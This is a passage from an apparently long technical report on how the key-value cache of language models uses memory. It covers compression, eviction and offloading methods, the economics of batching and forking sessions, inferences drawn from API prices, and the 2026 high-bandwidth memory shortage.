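| DeepSeek-V3 | latent, 16 bits | 70 GB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | latent and sparse | about 49 GB | about 8 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | latent, 8 bits | 35 GB | 35 GB |
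| Kimi K3 | linear and latent, 8 bits | about 14 GB | about 14 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | merged tokens and sparse | 4.9 GB | 0.64 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | the same, shared across layers, 4 bits | 0.89 GB | 0.18 GB |

### What the savings cost in quality

DeepSeek tests its models on LongBench-V2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, before training them to follow instructions. V3.2 scored 40.2 per cent, V4 Flash (the smaller V4 model) 44.7, V4 Pro 51.5 and V4.1-Flash 45.2. All three newer models beat V3.2 with caches at most a tenth as large. But the training data improved between versions and the models differ in size, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the smaller caches.

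V4.1-Flash has a cache less than a fifth as large as V4 Pro's. It matches V4 Pro on many tests of knowledge and code, including MMLU-Pro (74.1 against 73.5), but scores 6.3 points lower on LongBench-V2, which hints that a smaller cache hurts performance on long inputs. However, it trails by even more, 42.3 against 55.2, on a test of short factual questions, where the cache hardly matters. V4.1-Flash has a third as many weights as V4 Pro, and that difference could explain both gaps.

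DeepSeek describes the loss from a 4-bit cache as marginal and the loss from some of its other shortcuts as negligible. To measure these losses properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same data with different caches, then test both versions on tasks that depend on a single detail in a very long text. Such details are the most likely to be lost when cache entries are merged.

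### Lower precision and eviction

A developer has to build these designs into a model during training, but an operator can shrink the cache of a finished model by storing each number less precisely or deleting tokens from the cache.

Storing keys and values at lower precision, called quantization, reduces both the memory they take up and the data that must be read. A few positions in the key vectors hold much larger numbers than the rest, so rounding everything on one scale destroys the small numbers. The KIVI method therefore gives each position in the keys its own scale and scales the values token by token, which lets it store both at 2 bits. Singh reports that another method, KVQuant, reaches 3 bits with almost no loss in predicting text, while 2 bits causes a modest loss that depends on the task. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *PackKV* that KIVI's 2-bit keys are 6.4 times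 smaller than 16-bit ones, not 8 times, because the scales also take up space.

PackKV goes further by reordering the stored tokens, whose order does not matter during decode because attention adds up its results. It rounds the numbers, groups similar tokens together and gives each group only as many bits as it needs. At the same loss of accuracy, its compression ratio was on average 2.5 times that of the best earlier quantization methods for keys and 2.8 times for values. The multiplication also became faster because the chip unpacks the numbers as it multiplies, without writing them back to memory.

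How much a smaller cache speeds up a session depends on what else the chip has to read. Singh calculates that for Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens, reducing the cache from 16 to 2 bits speeds up a single session by at most 1.25 times, because reading the weights takes up most of each step. With 32 sessions, the limit is 4.8 times. These limits assume a cache that starts at 16 bits, like Llama's. V4.1-Flash has much less to gain because it already stores its cache at about 4 bits.

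Eviction deletes tokens that seem unimportant. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the end of the prompt attends to most. According to Singh, SnapKV closely matches the full cache on average benchmark scores while keeping about a quarter of the tokens. The main risk, which average scores hide, is that the model cannot recover a deleted token when an answer depends on it. Singh finds that accuracy on such tasks drops abruptly rather than gradually. An agent that returns to an early instruction after hours of work faces this risk. Quest keeps every token but reads only the parts of the cache that matter for the current step, so, like sparse attention, it saves bandwidth but not capacity.

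### Moving the cache to DRAM or flash

A server can also move a cache out of HBM without shrinking it. The usual link between a processor and ordinary DRAM, PCIe Gen5, carries about 64 GB per second, roughly a fiftieth of an H100's memory bandwidth. Moving a million-token cache over this link takes 8 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, 1.1 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 milliseconds for V4.1-Flash. Even 8 seconds may be acceptable once, when an agent resumes after a long pause. But if Llama's cache stayed in DRAM, the transfer would have to be repeated for every token, so the cache has to be in HBM while the model is generating tokens.

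DeepSeek keeps users' long-range caches on flash drives for at least 72 hours. In its V4 service, the uncompressed windows of recent tokens took up nearly half of that storage, although users rarely needed them for more than a few minutes. For V4.1, DeepSeek moved the windows to a small pool of DRAM. If a window has expired, the server rebuilds an approximation by reprocessing the last 128 tokens. An exact rebuild would require reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer. Moving the windows and using the smaller cache together reduced the long-term storage per session to an eighth.

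High-bandwidth flash would place flash chips next to the processor, stacked like HBM, with similar bandwidth and much more capacity. Wear may be less of an obstacle to keeping KV caches in flash than Ma and Patterson suggest, because each step adds to the cache without rewriting old entries. In a million-token session, DeepSeek-V3 reads 70 GB for each token and writes 70 kB.

*FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) estimates from DeepSeek's published traffic that each processor would write 23 to 27 TB of cache to flash a day. The most durable kind of flash survives about 100,000 write cycles, so 1 TB of it could absorb 55 TB of writes a day for five years. With a cache as small as V4.1-Flash's, each processor would write less than 0.4 TB a day for the same traffic.

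Delay is the harder problem. Flash takes about 4 microseconds to deliver the first data, 40 times as long as HBM. The design by Wang and colleagues therefore fetches data in advance into small SRAM buffers. It also spreads the data evenly over thousands of sections of flash, because one overloaded section holds up the rest. In their simulations, which limited each step to 100 milliseconds, a processor with six stacks of this flash produced on average 2.49 times as many tokens as one with HBM alone. No one has yet shown that result on real hardware.

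### Why batching does not help, and when it does

Batching makes inference cheap because all sessions use the same weights, but each session still needs its own cache. For Llama 405B at 8 bits, Davies and colleagues put the cache at 15.75 GB for one user with 64,000 tokens and 504 GB for 32 such users, exactly 32 times as much.

For very long sessions, reading the caches removes most of the benefit of a large batch. Llama 3.1 405B has 810 GB of weights at 16 bits. The table shows how many bytes one step reads per token it produces.

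| Sessions in the batch | Read per token, 8,000-token sessions | Read per token, million-token sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 814 GB | 1,326 GB |
| 10 | 85 GB | 597 GB |
| 100 | 12 GB | 524 GB |

With short sessions, a batch of 100 cuts the reading per token by a factor of 67. With million-token sessions, it cuts the reading by a factor of only 2.5, because each token still requires reading the session's own 516 GB cache, whatever the batch size. Singh calculates that, for this model, cache traffic exceeds weight traffic above a session length of 1.57 million tokens for a single session, 49,000 for a batch of 32 and 6,100 for a batch of 256.

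Sessions that start with the same text are an exception. Since later text never affects earlier keys and values, identical beginnings produce identical caches, and the server needs to keep only one copy. Serving software divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and lets several sessions point to the same block. When a session continues with text of its own, it gets new blocks from that point on. For forks, copies of one agent that continue separately from a common history, the total is:

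memory = bytes per token × (shared tokens + forks × own tokens per fork)

Suppose that an agent running on Kimi K2.6 has built up a million tokens of history, and an operator forks it a thousand times. The common history takes 35 GB once. If each fork then adds 10,000 tokens, the additions take 351 GB, and the total is 0.39 TB. A thousand unrelated agents with histories of the same length would need 35.5 TB. The advantage shrinks as the forks write more:

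| Own tokens per fork | 1,000 forks | 1,000 unrelated agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.39 TB | 35.5 TB | 92 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 TB | 38.6 TB | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.2 TB | 70.3 TB | 2 |

Forking can save reading as well, if the software fetches each shared block once and compares it with the current tokens of all the forks. It does not save arithmetic, because every fork still has to run its own comparison with the million shared tokens. For Kimi K2.6, that takes about 8.5 trillion calculations per new token. A thousand forks would keep the 72-GPU rack busy for 24 milliseconds per step even at its full rated speed, so the limit would be calculation speed instead of memory reading.

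Hybrid models gain less from forking. The state of a linear layer summarizes all the session's tokens so far, so each fork needs its own copy as soon as it adds a new token. At the illustrative 0.23 GB per session for Kimi K3, a thousand forks would need 230 GB for these states, more than the 138 GB the other layers would need if each fork added 10,000 tokens. To fork a session at an earlier point, the server must either have a saved copy of the state at that point or recompute it.

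The texts have to match from the first token, because a different name or date at the top changes the keys and values of everything after it. However, a method called CacheBlend can repair the cached keys and values of separately processed documents by recomputing a small part of them. Real traffic shares much less than a thousand forks would. *TokenStack* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) cites production records in which about 10 per cent of cache blocks accounted for 77 per cent of all reuse, while most blocks served only the request that created them. Short automated requests often shared their first few hundred tokens, and code-editing requests shared some files. Long reasoning requests produced large caches but shared almost nothing with each other.

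## What API prices show about speed and long context

Companies with closed models rarely publish their cache or batch sizes, but they publish their prices. Developers pay per token to use these models through an API (application programming interface), with separate rates for input, output and cached input, which is text the server has already processed. If the rates follow costs, outsiders can use them to estimate how the service uses memory. Reiner Pope, a former Google chip architect, tried this in April 2026 in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*. Dwarkesh has invested in MatX, the chip startup Pope now heads.

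The table gives prices per million tokens for December 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last column is the price of fast or priority service divided by the standard price.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Fast or priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
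| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 2× |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | 2× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 2× |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 1.8× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 200,000 tokens | $2 | $0.20 | $12 | 1.8× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer prompts | $4 | $0.40 | $18 | 1.8× |

### Why output costs more than input

Decode is usually memory bound and prefill is usually compute bound. Pope infers from this that if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, decode must spend about five times as long reading memory as calculating.

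Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derived a similar ratio from hardware utilisation. Serving Llama 3 70B at a practical speed used about 17 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity during decode, while prefill could probably use 50 per cent or more. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output, as it did in OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

The direction of this inference is sound, but the exact ratio is weak evidence. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on every Claude model it lists, from Haiku 3.5 at $0.80 and $4 to Opus 4 at $15 and $75. Models of such different sizes are probably not all limited by memory bandwidth to the same degree. The ratio also stays at five in fast mode, which doubles both prices, and in Anthropic's service for non-urgent work, which halves both. Batch size affects the cost of decode far more than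 the cost of prefill, so the ratio would change across these services if prices tracked costs.

### The surcharge above 200,000 tokens

Pope's second inference starts from the higher price of long prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a simplified account of decode, calculation per token does not depend on context length, while cache reading grows with it. The cost of a token is therefore flat until reading takes longer than calculating, and rises from there. Pope assumes that Google set its threshold near that point. If the batch is large enough to make weight reading negligible, the two times are equal when:

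context length × cache bytes per token ÷ bandwidth = active weights ÷ multiplications per second

Pope uses a balance point of about 300 multiplications per byte and guesses that the model uses 100 billion weights per token, which gives:

cache bytes per token = 100 billion ÷ (300 × 200,000) ≈ 1,667

That is about a twentieth of what Kimi K2.6 needs, but Pope considers it plausible. A model with 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each, and one cache shared by all its layers, would need 2,048 bytes at one byte per number. A sparse model could store much more, because the formula counts only the bytes the chip reads.

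The result is proportional to the guessed number of active weights, so a model with 200 billion would have 3,333 bytes. It also depends on precision, because the figure of 300 multiplications per byte is for 8-bit arithmetic on current chips. At 4 bits, those chips do about twice as many, which halves the result. Using Epoch's measured efficiencies for calculation and memory would halve it again. The method therefore gives a range from about 400 to more than 3,000 bytes, even if Google did put the threshold at the crossover.

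There is also reason to doubt that cache reading caused the surcharge. Above the threshold, the price of input doubles, while the price of output rises by only half. If cache reading were the cause, the surcharge should fall mainly on output, since prefill spreads its reads over many tokens. The larger increase for input fits the arithmetic of attention better. Pope leaves this arithmetic out on the grounds that its effect only becomes noticeable at millions of tokens, but Erdil finds that models with latent attention often become limited by it at around 10,000 tokens. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch's formula implies that attention doubles the calculation per input token when the input reaches about 26,000 tokens.

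Pope argues that providers have to price close to their costs because a competitor could otherwise undercut them. The example suggests a wide gap, however. At Pope's rental price of about $2 per GPU-hour, an H100 running at its full 8-bit speed could do the arithmetic for 100 billion active weights for about $0.06 per million tokens. At the crossover, reading the cache takes equally long but can happen at the same time, so it need not add to the cost. Google charges $12 for those tokens, about 200 times as much. Real chips are much less efficient and often have spare capacity, but the gap is still large enough to allow for a larger model, a high margin or both.

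Other companies' surcharges look more like a shared convention than separate measurements of hardware. In October 2025, Anthropic raised the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $3 to $6 for input and from $15 to $22.50 for output above 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the threshold at 272,000 tokens, and OpenAI's September 2026 price list also doubled input prices and raised output prices by half. The three companies chose the same two multipliers even though they have different models and partly different chips.

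Most of these surcharges have since disappeared from the price lists. For Claude 4.6 and later models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a prompt of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. OpenAI's November price list has no separate long-context prices, although the company does not appear to have announced a change. Google Cloud lists a single input price for each Gemini 4 model, but still includes a general footnote about long-context rates above 200,000 tokens.

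By Pope's formula, a model with 100 billion active weights would need a cache of about 330 bytes per token to move the crossover to a million tokens. That is technically possible, since DeepSeek's two newest designs read about 180 and 640 bytes per token of context. But providers may instead have decided to spread the cost of long requests over all their customers, and prices alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

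### Fast modes and smaller batches

When Pope gave the lecture, fast modes offered about 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, for example, lists an Opus model at $30 for input and $150 for output in fast mode, compared with its normal prices of $5 and $25.

Pope attributes this mainly to smaller batches, which make each session faster but raise the cost per token. On a given set of chips, each step takes at least as long as reading the weights once, however much the customer pays.

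Very slow steps also bring little benefit, because chips can read their entire HBM in 15 to 20 milliseconds and a longer step would only give them time to read the same data again. Pope recommends a batch of at least 300 sessions times the ratio of total to active weights, and two or three times that in practice. The lecture uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek-V3, which gives 2,400 sessions. But the lecture's figures for the model, about 700 billion total weights and 37 billion active, give a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700 sessions.

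A smaller batch can make each session faster for less than six times the cost. In the example of Llama 3 8B on an H100, reducing the batch from 119 sessions to 32 makes each session 2.4 times as fast and raises the cost per token by about half. Reducing it from 119 to 8 makes each session 3.9 times as fast at 3.8 times the cost per token. Costs rise much more steeply near the speed limit, so a sixfold price could reflect costs if the standard service already ran fairly close to that limit.

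Fast modes have since become much cheaper. Anthropic now offers up to 2.5 times the speed on Claude Fable 5.2 for twice the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises the same gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also charges double for fast mode on its newest models. Better speculative decoding, which Pope names as a second way to raise speed, could explain part of the drop from six times the standard price to two. Newer chips or stronger competition could also explain part of it.

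OpenAI uses different hardware for its highest speeds. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI charges three times the standard price for this mode on its GPT-6.2 models through February 2027, and six times from March. The lower price is evidently promotional, since OpenAI's costs are unlikely to double on a date set in advance.

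Anthropic and Google both halve their prices for work that can wait, and OpenAI takes 30 per cent off for a two-hour window and 40 per cent off for an eight-hour one. Pope expected a slow mode to save little, because each session needs its own calculation and cache reads however large the batch is. But a provider that has hours to finish the work can run it when its chips would otherwise be idle, a saving unrelated to memory.

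### Why more chips do not keep adding speed

An operator can exceed the speed limit of one set of chips by spreading the weights over more chips, so that each has less to read. Erdil's 2025 model calculates how much speed this can add. Its inputs are the language model's design and numerical precision, the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the bandwidth and delay of the links between chips, and a rental price of $2 per H100-hour. It compares many batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the work. The best combinations form a frontier along which more speed always costs more per token.

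In a simplified version for short contexts, the time per token on *N* chips is:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (*N* × bandwidth)

The second term is the reading time, which shrinks as the operator adds chips. The first is network delay. Each layer involves four matrix multiplications in sequence, and after each one, groups of about √*N* chips have to add up their partial results. A message between neighbouring chips takes about 1 microsecond, and the results have to travel around the group twice. These are the values for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, ignoring the fact that a single H100 could not hold it:

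| Chips | Reading the weights | Network delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Adding chips beyond 26 slows the service regardless of budget, because the added network delay outweighs the time saved on reading from memory. At the fastest setting, network delay limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by 20 per cent or less at short contexts, while in this example halving the network delay would cut it by about 35 per cent. Market data from 2024 support this. Groq's chips each had up to 80 TB per second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, but ran models only two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA-based service.

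The full model adds the bandwidth of the links between chips. Larger batches produce larger partial results, which take longer to send over those links, so an operator who wants speed has to use smaller batches and spread each read of the weights over fewer tokens. In the simplified version, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Limited link bandwidth makes that gap much wider.

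The main results apply to H100 chips and to models from 2023 and 2024, with speculative decoding that accepts 80 per cent of guesses. The fastest settings maximise speed regardless of cost. For the balanced settings, Erdil assumes that a token's value to customers is proportional to a power of the speed at which it arrives. Erdil finds that a power of about 3 fits the market data, but uses 4 for these figures.

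| Model | Fastest setting, tokens per second | Chips needed | Balanced setting, tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8 bits | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8 bits | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8 bits | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4, reported design, 16 bits | 106 | 460 | 61 | $4.53 |

OpenAI's Ultrafast mode is faster than all of these, so the table describes NVIDIA hardware of that period rather than a lasting limit. The assumption about how much customers value speed may also be too strong. If value rises with the cube of speed, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast is worth almost 16 times as much, and even the old fast mode would have been a bargain for everyone.

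At long contexts, bandwidth becomes the main constraint again. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kB of cache per token, so with a context of 100,000 tokens the chips read 36 GB for each output token. That reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. A larger batch does not reduce this cost, although mixing long requests with short ones can help somewhat. For DeepSeek-V3, which stores about 60 kB per token, Erdil expects the cost to be roughly a sixth as high when speed is not a priority.

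### What cache prices suggest about storage

Reusing a stored cache is much cheaper than processing the text again, and the discount is growing. Anthropic's cached input usually costs 10 per cent of the normal price, but 5 per cent on Opus 5.5 and 2.5 per cent on Fable 5.1. OpenAI's cached input price fell from 10 per cent of the normal price on GPT-6 Astra to 5 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Agents benefit most from cheaper cached input. In the late coding step from SemiAnalysis' data, more than 99 per cent of the input came from a cache. That step would cost about 8 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 if Anthropic charged its usual 25 per cent extra for storing new tokens. It would cost 22 cents at the older 10 per cent cache rate and $1.91 without a cache.

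Customers also pay to store a cache, and the price depends on how long they keep it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. Dwarkesh suggested that the two periods correspond to HBM and ordinary DRAM, but Pope argued that they correspond to slower storage.

Pope compares the cost of holding a cache with the cost of fetching it. Recomputing the cache each time avoids the holding cost but makes each fetch expensive. Keeping it in HBM makes fetches cheap but holding expensive, because a waiting cache takes up space that active sessions could use. Cheaper storage tiers fall in between. An operator makes full use of a device's capacity and bandwidth if it keeps each item for about as long as the device takes to read all its contents once. Pope estimates this time at 20 milliseconds for HBM, 1 to 10 seconds for DRAM, about a minute for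 flash and about an hour for hard disks. On these rough figures, a five-minute cache would be on flash and a one-hour cache on disk.

Flash is a reasonable guess for both. The Micron 9650 drive takes 18 minutes to read in full, which fits a holding time of minutes to an hour. A 20 TB hard disk that reads 250 MB per second would need 22 hours, much longer than Pope assumes. DeepSeek's 72-hour storage on flash shows that operators do not have to follow the rule. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes of storage, and Anthropic charges the same multiple for five minutes, so the price does not identify the device.

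Google's prices allow a more direct check, because Google bills for cache storage by the hour. It charges $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At Pope's estimate of 1,667 bytes per token, those tokens would fill 1.7 GB, which would cost about 4 cents an hour to keep in an H100's HBM at $2 per GPU-hour. Google charges about a hundred times that, even though HBM is the most expensive of these places to keep a cache. Either the model stores far more per token than Pope estimated, which sparse attention would allow, or the price is well above cost.

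Competition could also explain many of these prices. Forkast notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same prices Anthropic had set days earlier for Fable 5.1, and attributes the match to a strategy of protecting margins. The two companies again charge the same input and output prices as each other for their November models.

### Whether context lengths have levelled off

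Pope also used memory to explain why context lengths stopped growing. In this account, they rose from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 around the time of GPT-4, then stayed there for a year or two. He thinks costs balance in that range and sees no good way past it, because HBM is improving slowly and very sparse attention harms quality. This limit matters because, according to Dwarkesh, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others have suggested that AI workers could learn on the job simply by keeping everything in context. Dwarkesh estimates that a month of work would take 100 million tokens.

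The range was already out of date as a description of products. Google's *What is a long context window?* announced in early 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro could process a million tokens, up from 32,000, and that researchers had successfully tested 10 million. Anthropic now includes a million tokens at its standard rates, and GPT-6 Astra accepts 1.05 million. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in a single response.

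A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. The largest context in these companies' main products has stayed near a million tokens for almost three years, and typical contexts are much shorter. The median request in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions had about 142,000 input tokens, which is within Pope's range. Even without a surcharge, users have a reason to keep contexts short, because they pay for the whole history at every step. On Claude Fable 5.2, the cached input for one step costs about 3 cents at 142,000 tokens and 20 cents at a million.

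Memory is a less convincing explanation for the million-token limit. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rate of 0.89 GB per million tokens, a session of 100 million tokens would need 89 GB, less than a third of the HBM on one Rubin chip. If reads grew in proportion, the chip would read about 18 GB per output token, which would take roughly a millisecond at full bandwidth. The session would fit, but it would be expensive because it would take up memory that could serve many shorter ones. Fitting it in memory also wouldn't ensure that the model could find and use the right details among 100 million tokens, and storing so little data per token might make that harder.

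## The high-bandwidth memory shortage of 2026

Demand for HBM exceeded supply in 2026, and market researchers expect its average price to more than double in 2027. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. AI chips took more than 90 per cent of HBM output in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that HBM made up 63 per cent of the component costs of AI chips in late 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, while the processor dies made up about 13 per cent.

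### How manufacturers build a stack

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, whose logic circuits connect the stack to the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how manufacturers make a stack. They etch tiny vertical holes through the DRAM wafers and fill them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry power and data between the layers. They then grind the wafers thin, add solder bumps and bond the dies together. SK hynix solders all the layers in one heating step, while Samsung and Micron press each layer into place with heat.

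A packaging company, usually Taiwan's TSMC, mounts the finished stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a base with very fine wiring. An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board. The stacks can sit along only two of the processor's edges, because the other two carry its links to other chips.

Every extra layer adds a bond that can fail. If 99 per cent of bonds succeed, 92 per cent of 8-layer stacks and 89 per cent of 12-layer stacks will have no failed bonds. Patel and colleagues think manufacturers lose even more yield earlier, when they make the dies. The industry standard also limits a stack's height to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer, so stacks with more layers need thinner dies, which warp and break more easily.

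Production also depends on a few suppliers of specialised machines. Until late 2024, SK hynix bought all its bonding machines for HBM from one Korean company, Hanmi. After SK hynix ordered from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in April 2025. Patel and colleagues judged that if the engineers had stayed away, SK hynix would have had to stop shipping HBM within months, if not weeks.

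### Why output rises slowly

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the current standard for server and PC memory, for the same capacity, Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni said at the Hot Chips conference on 23 August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) explains that an HBM4 die has 256 separately accessible banks of memory, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die, and that running them in parallel takes extra area for data paths, power and through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections through the die. An HBM3E die can deliver 256 GB per second, compared with about 8 GB per second for a DDR5 die. Sreeramaneni said the difference in wafer area grows with each generation and that Micron could close it only by giving up performance, which it will not do.

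Market data support the figure of three times as many wafers per bit for HBM as for other DRAM. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, estimates HBM's share of the three companies' DRAM wafers and of their total DRAM output in bits. The last column shows the wafers-per-bit ratio these shares imply.

| Year | Share of wafers | Share of bits | Wafers per bit, relative to other DRAM |
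|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The shares are rounded, so the size of the rise after 2025 is uncertain.

Manufacturers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM by adding TSV equipment, but each converted wafer removes about three times as much ordinary memory as it adds in HBM. Manufacturers also have less reason to convert now. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM more than tripled in the first three quarters of 2026, and TrendForce calculates that a wafer of DDR5 server memory has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter. Tom's Hardware says HBM sells for about five times the price of DDR5 per bit, but that figure probably predates the rise in DDR5 prices. HBM uses about three times the silicon per bit, so at five times the price, a wafer of HBM would still bring in much more revenue than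 a wafer of DDR5.

The research firm TechInsights says new factories take at least three years, as reported in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다* (박, 2026). Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four factories in south-western Korea, but the government's target for preparing the industrial site alone is up to five years.

The next limit is the TSV equipment. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that Samsung and SK hynix will raise their combined TSV capacity by 42 per cent, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2027. Packaging capacity, which is used to mount stacks beside processors, should grow by 83 per cent over the same period. Packaging was a bottleneck in earlier years, but on these figures memory will be the tighter constraint.

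### Prices and advance orders

Buyers still had the upper hand when NVIDIA began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, and they obtained low prices, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). The market then turned quickly, but S&P Global (2026) reported in January 2026 that analysts expected steep price rises for ordinary DRAM and "far more restrained" ones for HBM. Because suppliers set HBM prices once a year, the shortage will mostly show up in 2027 contract prices.

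On 29 September, TrendForce forecast that the average HBM price would rise by 121 per cent in 2027. In November, it put the rise at 122 per cent, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. Nearly all of the forecast increase comes from higher prices for the same memory. HBM4, which is more expensive, is expected to grow from 31 to 51 per cent of shipments, but at 2026 prices that shift would raise the average by only about 7 per cent.

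Buyers are committing to memory purchases far in advance. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported on 4 August that manufacturers had largely allocated their 2027 output. *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* (鲍), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that buyers typically get 60 to 70 per cent of what they ask for. NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October, mainly for memory, according to Sean.

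SK hynix expects the shortage to last longest. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). On 28 October, the company said the shortage could last through 2030 and that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The claim in the title of Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) is stronger, but it counts orders still under negotiation as well as signed ones.

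### Smaller stacks

Chip designers are responding by putting less memory on each chip. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had planned 12-layer HBM4E for Rubin Ultra, its next large chip, but in the third quarter of 2026 began considering 8-layer stacks and the older HBM4. TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM4 to overtake the 12-layer version in the second half of 2027.

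An 8-layer stack holds a third less memory than a 12-layer one but can have the same bandwidth, because bandwidth depends on the number and speed of a stack's connections rather than its height. The 8-layer stack costs 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabit because the cost of the base die is spread over less memory (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). A whole stack is therefore 20 to 27 per cent cheaper.

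With smaller stacks, the same number of DRAM dies can equip 50 per cent more processors. Total memory stays the same, while total bandwidth and calculation speed rise by half. This helps with work limited by bandwidth or calculation speed, but adds no room for more caches. Smaller stacks are slightly worse for long agent sessions, because operators need more chips for the same memory and may have to load more copies of the weights.

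The shortage has also affected ordinary DRAM, the slower memory where a server would naturally put the caches of waiting agents. TrendForce says NVIDIA decided to halve the amount of it on its Vera Rubin modules.

### Whether a glut could follow

High memory prices have repeatedly led manufacturers to build too much capacity. IDC (2026), a market research firm, wrote in June that the conditions behind the price rises "won't hold indefinitely". Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks for US policy. Price growth is already slowing for ordinary DRAM. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects quarterly rises to shrink from 10–15 per cent at the end of 2026 to 0–5 per cent in late 2027, and Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle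 of the year.

Investors also fear that AI spending will slow. Ganglani notes that this was the main reason SK hynix's shares were still about 50 per cent below their mid-year peak after its record results in October. The Bank of Korea estimated that Korean exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by up to $100 billion if large US technology companies cut back.

Reported demand may also be inflated. SK hynix says requests for HBM are more than twice what it can ship, but a buyer that expects to receive two thirds of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. And the company benefits when customers believe they have to sign long-term agreements early. Prices under those agreements still follow the market within an agreed range, according to ServerNews' *SK Hynix* (2026).

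New factories take three years or more to build, so a glut before about 2029 would probably have to come from weaker demand. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027. The chairman of SK hynix's parent group expects demand for AI chips to grow by 60 to 100 per cent. At the low end of that range the shortage would stop getting worse, and at the high end it would grow considerably. A forecast for 2030 deserves much less confidence than one for 2027, given how far expectations for HBM moved between January and September 2026. A glut would help anyone running AI agents, because the extra memory could hold more sessions.

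### What one stack holds

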